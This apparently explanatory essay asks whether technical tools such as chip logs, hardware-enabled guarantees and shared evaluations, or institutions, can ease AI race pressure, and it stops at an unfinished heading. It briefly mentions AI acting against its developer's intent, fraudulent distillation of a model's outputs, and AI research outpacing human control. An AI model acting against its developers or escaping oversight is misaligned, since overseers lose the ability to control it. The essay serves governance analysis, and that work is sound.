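# Can technical tools reduce race pressure in AI development, or only institutions?

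## Structural risk, race pressure, and what counts as a tool or an institution

Race pressure is the incentive for a company or state to develop artificial intelligence (AI) faster, or with less care, than it would if its rivals were not advancing. The rivals are mostly a few large companies, the best known of them American, and the governments of the United States and China. Some people who want to reduce this pressure look to technical tools, such as methods for checking what a rival's computer chips are doing, or AI model tests that several developers accept. Others think only institutions with the authority to permit, inspect and punish can reduce it, because they see the problem as political rather than technical. A third group would design the tools and institutions together.

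### Accidents, misuse and structure

The vocabulary for this kind of danger comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 essay *Thinking About Risks From AI*. At the time, most analysts divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse is when a person uses AI to do harm, for instance by faking a video to disrupt an election. An accident is when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Both categories focus on a single agent, a malicious user or a careless engineer, whose better behaviour would have made the harm much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective for cases where the level of risk would stay about the same even if one agent behaved differently. They compare this to studying an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off.

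Their example is a crash in early 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed someone. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. One engineer could have left the brake on, which might have prevented this crash, but the next engineer with the same boss and competitors would have faced the same temptation to switch it off.

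Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that AI can change the situation in which people make decisions, and that the situation can also change how people build AI. As an example of the first, if AI helped one state find another's hidden nuclear missiles, both would have reason to strike early in a crisis. Race pressure is mainly an example of the second. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, gives economic and geopolitical race dynamics as a present-day example of structural risk, which can lead a competitor to release an unsafe model before testing it properly. He also notes that some researchers think most AI risks are fundamentally structural. If they are right, the label is not much use for sorting risks, though it still draws attention to incentives. A workable definition of a structural risk is one that arises from how several actors' incentives interact and that no single actor or system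 could remove by behaving better.

Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI developers, adopted the category of structural risk and then set it aside. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, including Dafoe, 2025) sorts risks into misuse, misalignment (the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent), mistakes and structural risks. Its summary defines structural risks as harms from "multi-agent dynamics", involving several people, organisations or AI systems, that "would not have been prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour", or by fixing the alignment or safety controls of any one system. The body of the paper defines them as harms that no human or AI intends, and whose cause lasts long enough that people have, in principle, plenty of time to counteract it.

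Race pressure fits the first definition well but the second rather badly. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI will speed up AI research until developers have very little time to react to problems. Their list of structural problems includes AI companions and entrenched dictatorships, but not a race between developers. They mention a possible "race to the bottom on safety" elsewhere, as a reason for the industry to agree on standards.

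They leave structural risks out because each often requires "a bespoke approach", because an AI developer is badly placed to address risks that often call for new norms or institutions, and because one technical solution for all or most of them is unlikely. This argument is about the limits of what one company's safety researchers can do. It does not rule out a technical measure that helps with one particular structural risk, and they add that better alignment techniques would give governments more to regulate with.

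### Race pressure between companies and between states

Race pressure between companies is commercial. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a firm that delays a model for extra testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. Because many harms from AI fall on third parties, the firm has little financial reason to accept that loss. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), warns of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the more than 1,200 AI company employees behind the Pacing the Frontier petition acknowledge that any single company would lose too much by slowing down alone.

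Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain) is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's, once the added chance of catastrophe is counted. Advocates of racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the paper's illustration of that view, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Only the order of the numbers matters. A side that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races, so both race and each gets 2.

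Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. Assuming no new safeguards, the panel gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest of 24 risks. It put the chance that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, at 16.6%. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, only five risks stayed above 10%, and competitive dynamics was not one of them. These figures are beliefs rather than observed frequencies, but the panel evidently thought race pressure could be at least partly remedied.

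States face similar pressure, with less to restrain it. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can bind all competitors at once, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that no comparable authority stands above countries. One state's defensive measures can look like a threat to another, which responds in kind. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, fear an intense form of it, because some people believe that the first country to build AI far beyond human ability could dominate the rest. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

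The two levels also reinforce each other, since rivalry between states can serve as a reason not to restrain rivalry between companies. In September 2026, US House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development, and that AI companies can regulate themselves. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, cites these remarks from Reuters.

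### Whether there is a race at all

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that competition in AI is not a race because it has no finish line. The space race could end with a Moon landing, but a lead in AI is temporary because knowledge leaks. OpenAI kept its methods quiet when it released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024. The release still proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese firms used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models to train their own. On this view, a country that accelerates its AI development mostly helps its rivals accelerate theirs.

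Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a race needs a finish line, and note that nobody speaks of a GDP race. But they think AI could have one in the form of a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder take control of everyone else. Whether such a lead is possible depends heavily on whether AI systems can improve themselves fast enough for a small head start to compound. Arbel and Tokson doubt that this will happen, since returns usually diminish, hardware and electricity run short, and rivals would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. Rendall and colleagues argue that the early stages of self-improvement may already be visible in the work that AI coding agents do in building AI.

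A separate objection concerns who is racing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage arguing that the race between the United States and China began as a fiction, promoted almost entirely in the West and often by people who profit from it, and that the real race to AGI is among mostly American companies. Rendall and colleagues likewise find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

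None of this rules out race pressure as defined above, which requires only that a rival's progress gives someone a reason to hurry. A company that fears losing customers next quarter has such a reason even if there is no finish line. Arbel and Tokson themselves worry that talk of a race creates one. The dispute does affect how strong the pressure is. Modest reassurance may be enough to slow a competitor down if coming second means losing some market share, but hardly any reassurance will be enough if it means subjugation.

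### A test for tools and institutions

A tool is a device, method or document format that produces information or limits what hardware can do, and has no authority of its own. An institution is a lasting set of rules together with people or bodies entitled to decide, inspect, judge and respond. One way to tell them apart is that only a tool still does its work when nobody is entitled to act on its output.

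A log on an AI chip that records when the chip ran and how hard is a tool, because it keeps recording whether or not any inspector has the right to respond to what it shows. A safety case template, which is a standard outline for arguing that a system is safe, is also a tool, because a developer can fill one in and learn something from it even in a country with no regulator. A licensing agency is an institution. It decides whether a developer may go ahead, but it is only giving advice if nobody has the authority to stop a developer who goes ahead without a licence.

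The hard case is a chip that runs only approved work. By the test it is a tool, since it blocks unapproved work with no official present. Yet it prevents the forbidden act instead of reporting it, and people normally expect prevention to come from an institution. The chip also depends on an authority, because somebody has to decide which jobs to approve and hold the cryptographic key that signals approval. Without someone entitled to do this, the chip will either block everything or run whatever is approved by whoever has obtained the key. It is sensible to count the lock as a tool and the keyholder as an institution, which makes a proposal for such chips a proposal for both.

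The test depends on how one describes the work. A chip log can record without any authority behind it, but it needs that authority to deter cheating. Here "work" means a tool's immediate function, because the definition should not settle whether tools also deter anyone, which is the matter in dispute.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Suppose two states agree not to train any AI model above a certain size. Monitoring means collecting evidence about what each state is doing, for example from chip logs or satellite pictures of data centres. Verification means judging from that evidence whether a state is keeping this specific promise. Enforcement is what the other state does about a breach. Zwetsloot and Dafoe draw part of this distinction when they say that a working agreement needs, among other things, "technical means to monitor" the agreed lines and "political means to credibly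 punish" those who cross them. Verification is partly technical and partly political, because it needs both good evidence and someone whose reading of it the parties will accept.

Three kinds of tool come up most often in proposals to ease race pressure.

Compute verification is a set of methods for checking claims about where AI chips are and what their owners use them for. "Compute" covers the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, but chips are physical objects.

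The UK defence standard that Shah and colleagues quote defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument may be that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm, or that it has the ability but safeguards keep the risk tolerably low.

A shared evaluation is a test of an AI model that several developers or governments all run or accept. Evaluators typically give the model tasks that stand in for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, and take failure as evidence that the model lacks that ability. Rendall and colleagues consider current measurements of AI capability imprecise and often inaccurate, which limits how much a rival can rely on the results.

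### What a category error is

The complaint that a search for such tools is a category error borrows an idea from *Descartes' myth*, by the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949). In Ryle's example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries, laboratories and offices, and then asks where the University is. He mistakenly expects the University to be another building, when it is the way in which everything he has seen is organised. Critics of the toolkit suspect a similar confusion in someone who inspects a chip log, a template and a test and asks which of them will restrain the race, though they mean at least three different things by the charge. The comparison only partly supports the critics, because the University does not exist apart from its colleges and libraries, and restraint may likewise consist in how people organise instruments, inspectors and rules.

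Philosophers have no agreed definition of a category mistake, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* explains, and it is unclear how stock examples such as "the number two is blue" relate to Ryle's larger philosophical targets. Calling something a category mistake therefore proves nothing unless one specifies the confusion. Here the term means treating a political problem as an engineering one.

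Ryle also warns against joining different types of thing with "or", as the phrase "tools or institutions" does. He writes that it would be ridiculous to say a woman came home either in a flood of tears or else in a sedan chair, although each may be true. But choosing between tools and institutions makes sense as a question about causes. A crash barrier and a speed limit have little in common, and one can still ask which of them reduced deaths on a road, or whether either would have done so alone. For AI, the question is whether a device, a method or a document format, with no new authority behind it, can weaken the incentive to go faster than one thinks safe, or whether that incentive weakens only when somebody has the right to decide and the power to respond.

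## The case that races need institutions and have no technical solution

In *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban*, published in October 1964, Wiesner and York (1964) concluded that no invention would get the United States or the Soviet Union out of the nuclear arms race. Jerome Wiesner had been President Kennedy's science adviser, and Herbert York had run a nuclear weapons laboratory and then research at the Pentagon. They observed that both countries had grown steadily stronger and less secure since the 1940s, and in their professional judgement "this dilemma has no technical solution". They estimated that a Soviet attack could have caused millions of American casualties in the early 1950s, tens of millions later that decade and about 100 million by 1964.

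Much of Wiesner and York's argument concerns defence. In the Battle of Britain, the defenders won by stopping no more than a tenth of the attacking force in each raid, because bombers that lasted ten raids on average could not do crippling damage. A country with nuclear missiles could have ten for every important target, so a defence that stopped nine in ten would still fail. The United States designed the Nike-Zeus system to shoot down warheads over its largest cities, but missile designers responded with decoys and multiple warheads, and the government abandoned the system before deploying it. Wiesner and York thought mass shelters would make matters worse, because the other side's planners would have to treat them as preparation for a first strike.

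Wiesner and York had given up only on technology that promises one side safety at the other's expense. They warned against looking to "science and technology only", but they were optimistic about a treaty banning all nuclear tests. They expected its "policing and inspection procedures" to build the confidence needed for disarmament. Inspection relies on instruments, so their article is poor support for the view that instruments have no place in ending a race. They also didn't think a treaty was enough by itself. The partial test ban, which had been in force for a year and still allowed underground explosions, did "no more than moderate" the race.

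### Hardin's class of problems

The ecologist Garrett Hardin quoted their judgement at the start of *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) and used it to define a class of problems that have no technical solution. A technical solution, in his sense, changes only the techniques of the natural sciences and requires little or no change in people's values or morality. His simplest example of a problem without one is winning at noughts and crosses against an opponent who understands the game.

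Hardin's best-known example is a pasture open to everyone. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it, while all the herders share the damage from overgrazing. Each therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin was writing mainly about population growth. He distrusted appeals to conscience because people without one would benefit from everyone else's restraint. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", as with taxes. Few people enjoy paying them, but most accept a compulsory system because a voluntary one would favour those who paid nothing.

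Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

1. Racing pays each party more than holding back, whatever it knows about the others.
2. A tool changes what the parties know or what they can do. It does not change who may command or punish, so it leaves the rewards of racing as they were.
3. Race pressure lasts for as long as racing pays.
4. Therefore only rules with authority behind them can remove race pressure.

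The prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with 3 each for mutual restraint, 2 each for mutual racing, and 4 and 0 when only one side races, shows how strong this argument can be. Racing would still yield more even if each side could see the other's data centres perfectly. If an agency could take 3 from anyone who races, racing would yield 1 against a rival who holds back and −1 against one who races, while holding back would still yield 3 and 0. Both sides would then prefer restraint because the agency had changed the payoffs, which perfect information alone would not do.

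### Does racing always pay?

The claim that racing is the better choice whatever a side knows holds when both sides choose once, at the same moment. But companies and governments choose repeatedly and can respond to what they see. Suppose neither side expects the contest to end soon. Over ten months, mutual restraint at 3 a month gives each side 30. If one side starts racing and its rival notices and does the same after two months, the first side gets 4 a month for two months and 2 a month for eight, a total of 24. If the rival takes six months to notice, the first side gets 32 and comes out ahead. Quick detection can therefore make restraint worthwhile even without an authority to enforce it, because the rival can punish cheating by racing too. This fails if a few months' lead is decisive, because the rival then has no time to respond.

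The parties may also be wrong about how much they would gain from racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe they are. If so, persuasion could relieve some of the pressure without any new authority, which the numbered argument overlooks. Wiesner and York's case for a test ban relied on a similar correction. They compared ways to improve a missile force, such as better accuracy or more missiles, and found that the only one that required nuclear tests would improve it least. Giving up tests therefore meant losing fairly little. Advocates of limits on AI training have a harder task, because many companies and governments believe that what they would give up is extremely valuable.

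### Can a tool change what racing pays?

The weakest step in the argument is the inference in premise 2. A tool has no authority, but it could still change the rewards of racing, because they also depend on what people can do and how soon others find out.

Suppose most advanced chips cannot run very large training jobs without approval, so a side that races alone makes slow progress and gets 2.5 instead of 4. Neither side now gains by being the first to race, since 2.5 is less than the 3 it gets when both hold back. Each would still race if it expected the other to, so monitoring the other side becomes useful in a way it wasn't before. An authority still has to require such chips and control the approvals, but the slower progress deters racing without a fine or court order.

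Sometimes a tool could even work without the authority. *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the argument that if clean technology became cheaper than dirty fuel, every country would want it, and governments would have no burden to fight over. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a safety method that also made models better or cheaper to build. No developer would gain by skipping it, though all would still have a reason to hurry.

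Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, but it sets a demanding standard. A tool that cut the reward for racing alone from 4 to 3.2 would reduce the pressure to race but not remove it, because racing would still be profitable. A company with other reasons for caution might then hold back.

### Weinberg's defence of the technological fix

The opposing tradition also came out of the nuclear laboratories. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965, according to Johnston's *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (2018). In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), Weinberg reasoned that social problems are hard because solving them means persuading many people to act against their immediate interests, while solving a technological problem requires far fewer decisions. He therefore looked for inventions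 that would work without people having to change. He thought a safer car, for example, was probably a surer way to reduce road deaths than a campaign for careful driving.

His boldest example was war. He argued that religious leaders had urged people to love their neighbours, with little success, whereas the hydrogen bomb left them with "no rational alternative to peace". The bomb gave nobody authority over the American or Soviet government, but it made a large war far less attractive to both. This is a direct counterexample to the idea that a device without authority leaves incentives unchanged. However, the bomb did not stop the arms race that Wiesner and York described, which was a race to build and deliver these weapons.

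Weinberg admitted that technical fixes tend to be "incomplete and metastable" and to replace one social problem with another. Yet he recommended more technology, civil defence, to steady the peace that the bomb had imposed. He thought an irresponsible leader would be less tempted to attack a protected population. Two years earlier, Wiesner and York had rejected shelters as a step towards war, because planners on the other side would wonder why anyone wanted the protection. AI safety tools could divide opinion in the same way. A government might install secure chips to reassure a rival, but the rival might see them only as a way to hide a secret project.

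Weinberg, who coined the term "technological fix", also conceded that "technology will never replace social engineering", by which he meant law, education and moral persuasion. He thought technology could offer more options and, above all, time.

Later critics thought Weinberg had still conceded too little. Johnston describes several of them in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (2018). The philosopher Arne Naess argued that fixes favour the existing way of life and the interests behind it, because they start from a narrow idea of what would be reasonable to change. Another philosopher, Alan Drengson, thought short-term fixes could hide a problem's deeper sources. Johnston himself worries that faith in fixes may discourage people from examining the politics of an engineering solution. Weinberg's own proposal to scale down the Vietnam War by building a wall between North and South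 shows the danger. He lobbied for the wall, and called it an "amateurish notion" after hearing from his peers.

Other critics have tried to work out when technological fixes succeed. In a 2008 *Nature* article, described in ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson compared vaccines with methods of teaching children to read. Vaccines work reliably even in an American health system that the two call "notoriously dysfunctional", while no method of teaching reading has gained lasting dominance. They proposed three conditions for a successful fix. The technology must itself contain most of the link between cause and effect, people must be able to judge its results by fairly uncontroversial standards, and research must improve on a standardised technique that already exists.

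A chip that blocks large training runs largely meets the first condition, since it stops the run itself. A shared evaluation mostly fails it, because a worrying result doesn't restrain anyone until someone acts on it. The evaluation also falls short on the second condition, since experts disagree about how well such tests measure danger.

### Three meanings of "category error"

Someone who calls the search for a toolkit a category error may mean that tools are irrelevant to races, or that they help but are not enough alone. They may also mean that talk of a toolkit leads engineers, funders and officials to work on tools when they should be building political agreement.

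Only the charge that technical tools are irrelevant is a charge of category error in Ryle's sense, meaning that people are looking for a solution in the wrong class of things. A tool that is insufficient alone is in the right class but has to be combined with something else. The charge of misdirection concerns how people spend their time and money, and it could be true even of a very useful tool.

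### Ostrom's reply to Hardin

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying whether people who share a resource are as helpless as Hardin's herders. In her Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, she points out that the prisoners in the dilemma cannot cooperate because the investigators keep them apart, whereas herders and fishers can talk to one another and change the rules. Whether they succeed varies from place to place.

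In her laboratory version of the problem, eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that paid less as they overused it. Theory predicted that they would put 64 tokens into the resource, although 36 would have earned them considerably more. Without a chance to talk, they put in even more than 64. When they could talk face to face, they earned much more, although nobody enforced their promises. When they could pay to fine one another but not talk, they fined so often that the cost cancelled out the benefit. Groups that talked and chose to adopt their own system of fines did best, earning 90% of the possible maximum after subtracting the fines.

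Outside the laboratory, Ostrom looked for features that long-lasting fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems had and failed ones lacked, which she called design principles. One is that most of the people affected have a say in the rules. Another is that the monitors are users themselves or answer to them, and watch both the users and the resource. A third is that penalties start very low and rise with repeated offences. Others include clear boundaries, cheap ways to settle disputes and, for large systems, several layers of organisation. In two-thirds of the more than 100 studies that tested the principles, robust systems had most of them and failed systems did not.

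Her evidence complicates Hardin's argument because the coercion often came from the users rather than from a government above them. In a field experiment in Colombia, researchers imposed an ideal limit on forest use in some villages, with a one in 16 chance of inspection. Villagers there took more than those in other villages who had no imposed limit and had only talked with each other. This suggests that authority over AI need not come from a world government, and that companies or states might create it among themselves.

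But Ostrom's work does not support doing without institutions, because the successful groups had rules and people to apply them. Where people did not know one another and could not communicate, they behaved much as the pessimistic theory predicts. Her group also found no case in which users relied on the threat of ending cooperation permanently after one breach, though theories of how rivals might restrain each other often use this threat.

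How much of this carries over to AI is uncertain. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The struggle to govern the commons*, note that local arrangements have lasted for centuries in stable communities but often fail when change is rapid, a serious problem for a technology that changes every few months. McGinnis and Ostrom (1996), in *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, argue that cooperation has a similar underlying logic locally and globally. Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, thinks the principles largely apply to the risks of emerging technologies, with some changes. An AI race also differs from a fishery because a company or state may hope to win outright, whereas fishers who empty a lake all lose their living.

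Even with that discount, tools still matter. Monitoring is one of Ostrom's principles, and devices that make it easier or more trustworthy help the people who do it. But in most cases tools are not enough without an authority, provided that "authority" includes rules the parties make and enforce themselves. The exceptions are tools that make restraint worthwhile without any enforcement, and no such tool has been proven for AI.

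Whether technical work misdirects effort is harder to settle, particularly while few bodies have the authority to restrain an AI race. Work on chip meters may take time away from diplomacy, or the meters may make possible an agreement that diplomats could not otherwise reach. Institutions can also misdirect effort. Ostrom describes a comparison of 163 forests in which the 76 legally protected forests were no denser than the rest. By contrast, in a study of 178 groups of forest users, closer monitoring was associated with denser forest, whether or not the users had a formal organisation.

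## The case that tools can change a race

The claim that AI races have no technical solution depends on the assumption that each racer would keep racing even if it knew its rival was holding back. Many advocates of technical tools think that some companies and governments would hold back if they could be sure others were doing the same, and that they race because they can't be sure. Game theorists call this an assurance problem. If the advocates are right, a tool that lets each side check on the other would remove the obstacle to holding back.

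The earlier example of chips that need approval for very large training jobs shows how much assurance can matter. Each side gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 2.5 and leaves its rival with 0. Suppose one side thinks there is a 70% chance that the other will hold back. It expects 2.1 from holding back and 2.35 from racing, so it races. If better monitoring raises its estimate to 90%, with the payoffs unchanged, it expects 2.7 from holding back and 2.45 from racing, so it holds back.

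### From company promises to a pact without trust

The argument began when Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) warned, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety. They called this a collective action problem, of which Hardin's overgrazed pasture is another example.

By 2020, AI developers had published many ethical principles, but outsiders could rarely tell whether they kept to them. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, looked for ways developers could make "verifiable claims", statements precise enough to test against evidence. Among other things, they wanted to know whether a developer could check that its competitors would follow best practices "rather than cut corners to gain an advantage". They expected easier checking to reduce the pressure to cut corners.

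"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) called for a "toolbox" to support verifiable claims about AI development. Its ten recommendations include security features for AI chips and detailed measurement of a project's computing power use. Four of the ten concern institutions, including outside audits and rewards for people who find flaws. The paper treats institutions as fundamental because people are ultimately responsible for AI development.

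Brundage and colleagues also outlined how the argument applies to states, which generally enforce arms control agreements by threatening to respond in kind. States that cannot see what others are doing may assume that the others are cheating, and cheat too for fear of falling behind.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) asked how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an agreement on AI. Scher and Thiergart worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. They looked for checks that would catch a well-resourced government trying to cheat, so that neither country would have to rely on the other's goodwill.

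Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that governments may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, because holding back alone could put them at a strategic disadvantage. Holding back alone might also achieve little, because a country would still suffer if a careless developer elsewhere lost control of an AI system that then caused damage everywhere.

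Baker and colleagues observe that lawmakers in both the United States and China appear to have retreated from stricter proposals to avoid falling behind, which they offer as evidence that fear of rivals matters. But they also cite reporting that technology lobbyists pressed this argument on the US Congress. So some of the fear may be a convenient argument against regulation, and verification would not satisfy people who oppose regulation for other reasons.

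Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own if fully built. Three use devices in or attached to AI chips. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence agencies.

Shlomit Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the first workable pact "should be designed for a world without trust". She used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. She proposes that governments agree on warning signs, such as rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does on its own, and on which development steps would slow or pause when those signs appeared, rather than negotiate a speed limit for AI. Because perfect verification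 is impossible, she wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that keeping the agreement is the rational choice.

A tool can help with detection, but someone has to impose the penalty. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026), Wagman argues that the system for fighting financial crime is a better model than nuclear arms control, because private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure, whereas nuclear weapons were state programmes with identifiable sites. Under her proposed pact, independent panels would judge whether companies and states met agreed standards. Those that did would gain market access, and the others would face rising costs. The pact does not require the United States and China to trust each other, but it relies on institutions at least as much as on tools.

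Dong, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar argument in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, which asks whether trust should rest on unproven goodwill or on mechanisms that make deception harder and less worthwhile. Each side still has to trust the devices and the people who run them, which may be easier than trusting a rival government but isn't automatic.

### The Pacing the Frontier statement

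On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that applied the assurance argument to their own industry. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* later reported 1,273. The signatories included Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment work at Google, also signed, as did employees of Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Mistral.

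The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said society might therefore need "the option to buy time", but that competition was an obstacle. They asked the US government to support international work on both "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Pacing AI means limiting how fast its capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping.

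The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they "don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The statement is good evidence that some people inside the race would rather slow down together than alone. Several of them run the companies or direct their research. But signing required little of them and committed no company to anything. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the statement's wording. Wagman thinks it is fair to ask whether companies that lead a race have competitive reasons for wanting it to slow, although events later in the summer made her less suspicious.

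The signatories asked for "technical and governance tools" together, so they didn't have to choose between technical tools and institutions. They also left open who would decide when to slow down, which let people with different plans sign. Experts who spoke to Nolan thought the companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance for verifying a slowdown and holding every company to the same rules at once, which would take an institution. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote in a personal comment that he would also like companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

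### Why build before anyone has agreed

Firms that make verification equipment welcomed the statement. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* presents such equipment as a way for the two countries to pace AI "without having to naively trust one another". Amodo is a hardware engineering company with a pilot system under way, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It argues for starting work now, even if no agreement is close, so that governments have "radical optionality", meaning several workable designs to choose from.

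Tools need to be built early because a political opening may come suddenly and soon close. Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research before they can be used. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 11 attacks led to deep and relatively quick international cooperation, even between rivals. They suggest that an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss might do the same. The research done by then would determine whether governments had "a few nascent options or many tried-and-tested technologies".

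Scher and Thiergart point out that, even without new devices, inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if countries let them in. But countries may refuse. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, warn that the openness that current methods require could expose national security secrets, and could even worsen the race by helping rivals copy each other's technology. A device that confirmed that a training run had stayed below a limit, and revealed nothing else, would make inspection much easier for a government to accept. I think this is the best argument for early work on such tools, because they could make an agreement politically easier to reach as well as help to carry it out.

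The main risk is that engineers will build the wrong tools. Amodo acknowledges that some verification tools work for several rules and others for only one, and it asks companies and governments which claims they most want to check. Even a perfectly enforced rule may miss its purpose, because, as Baker and colleagues caution, proving that a model used less than a certain amount of computing does not prove that it is safe. Early funding is therefore safer in methods with many uses, such as locating chips. Scher and Thiergart add that many of the methods would also help a country regulate its own companies, so the work could be useful even without a treaty.

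### Chips that enforce a limit

Petrie and colleagues make a stronger claim for hardware. They write that, ideally, a trusted third party would inspect each country's AI projects and report only whether that country was following the rules. Since the major powers are unlikely to agree on one, Petrie and colleagues propose giving the job to a mechanism on the chips, which they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee.

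Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that could monitor the data going in and out. In the milder version, this processor would only produce evidence, for example that a model took less than an agreed amount of computing to train. In the stronger version, it would also block forbidden work, such as a very large training run without a current licence. An attempt to open the enclosure would wipe the secret keys that the chip uses to sign this evidence, and could permanently disable the chip.

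The stronger version would change what a country can gain by racing, as well as what its rivals know. It could stop terrorists who do not care about punishment and states powerful enough to resist it. Even a powerful state could not easily leave the agreement, because its existing chips would keep enforcing the rules. But a state that can manufacture chips could leave gradually by making new ones without the mechanism, so the hardware would only delay a determined state and give its rivals time to respond.

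Petrie and colleagues say that anyone from a chip's owner to a quorum of states could write the chip's rules. A limit that the owner can lift at will would do little to reassure a rival, so an international version would require several key states, or a large majority, to sign any change. The chips might also stop working unless they received an update every few months. A government could then try to halt everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next update. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, plan for such deadlocks by extending the life of old updates and giving the chips a baseline set of rules to fall back on.

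Aarne and Petrie also expect that countries would need to create an international body to standardise the design, oversee production and register chips and the factories that make them. They suggest stationing a representative of each major bloc at the production sites. If the blocs could not agree on a single processor, each could supply its own, and the device would lock whenever the processors' outputs differed. This would reduce the need for trust, although both blocs would still have to accept the enclosure around the processors.

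Such a system would have what Petrie and colleagues call "significant potential for abuse", since whoever controlled the rules could decide what others were allowed to compute. They propose requiring several major states to approve every rule. Baker and colleagues likewise urge caution about verification tools that also enforce rules. Governments using the hardware would still have to make a political decision, but they would make much of it earlier, by agreeing on what to forbid before any violation. Agreement might be easier then, because nobody would stand accused of cheating.

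### Locks on nuclear weapons

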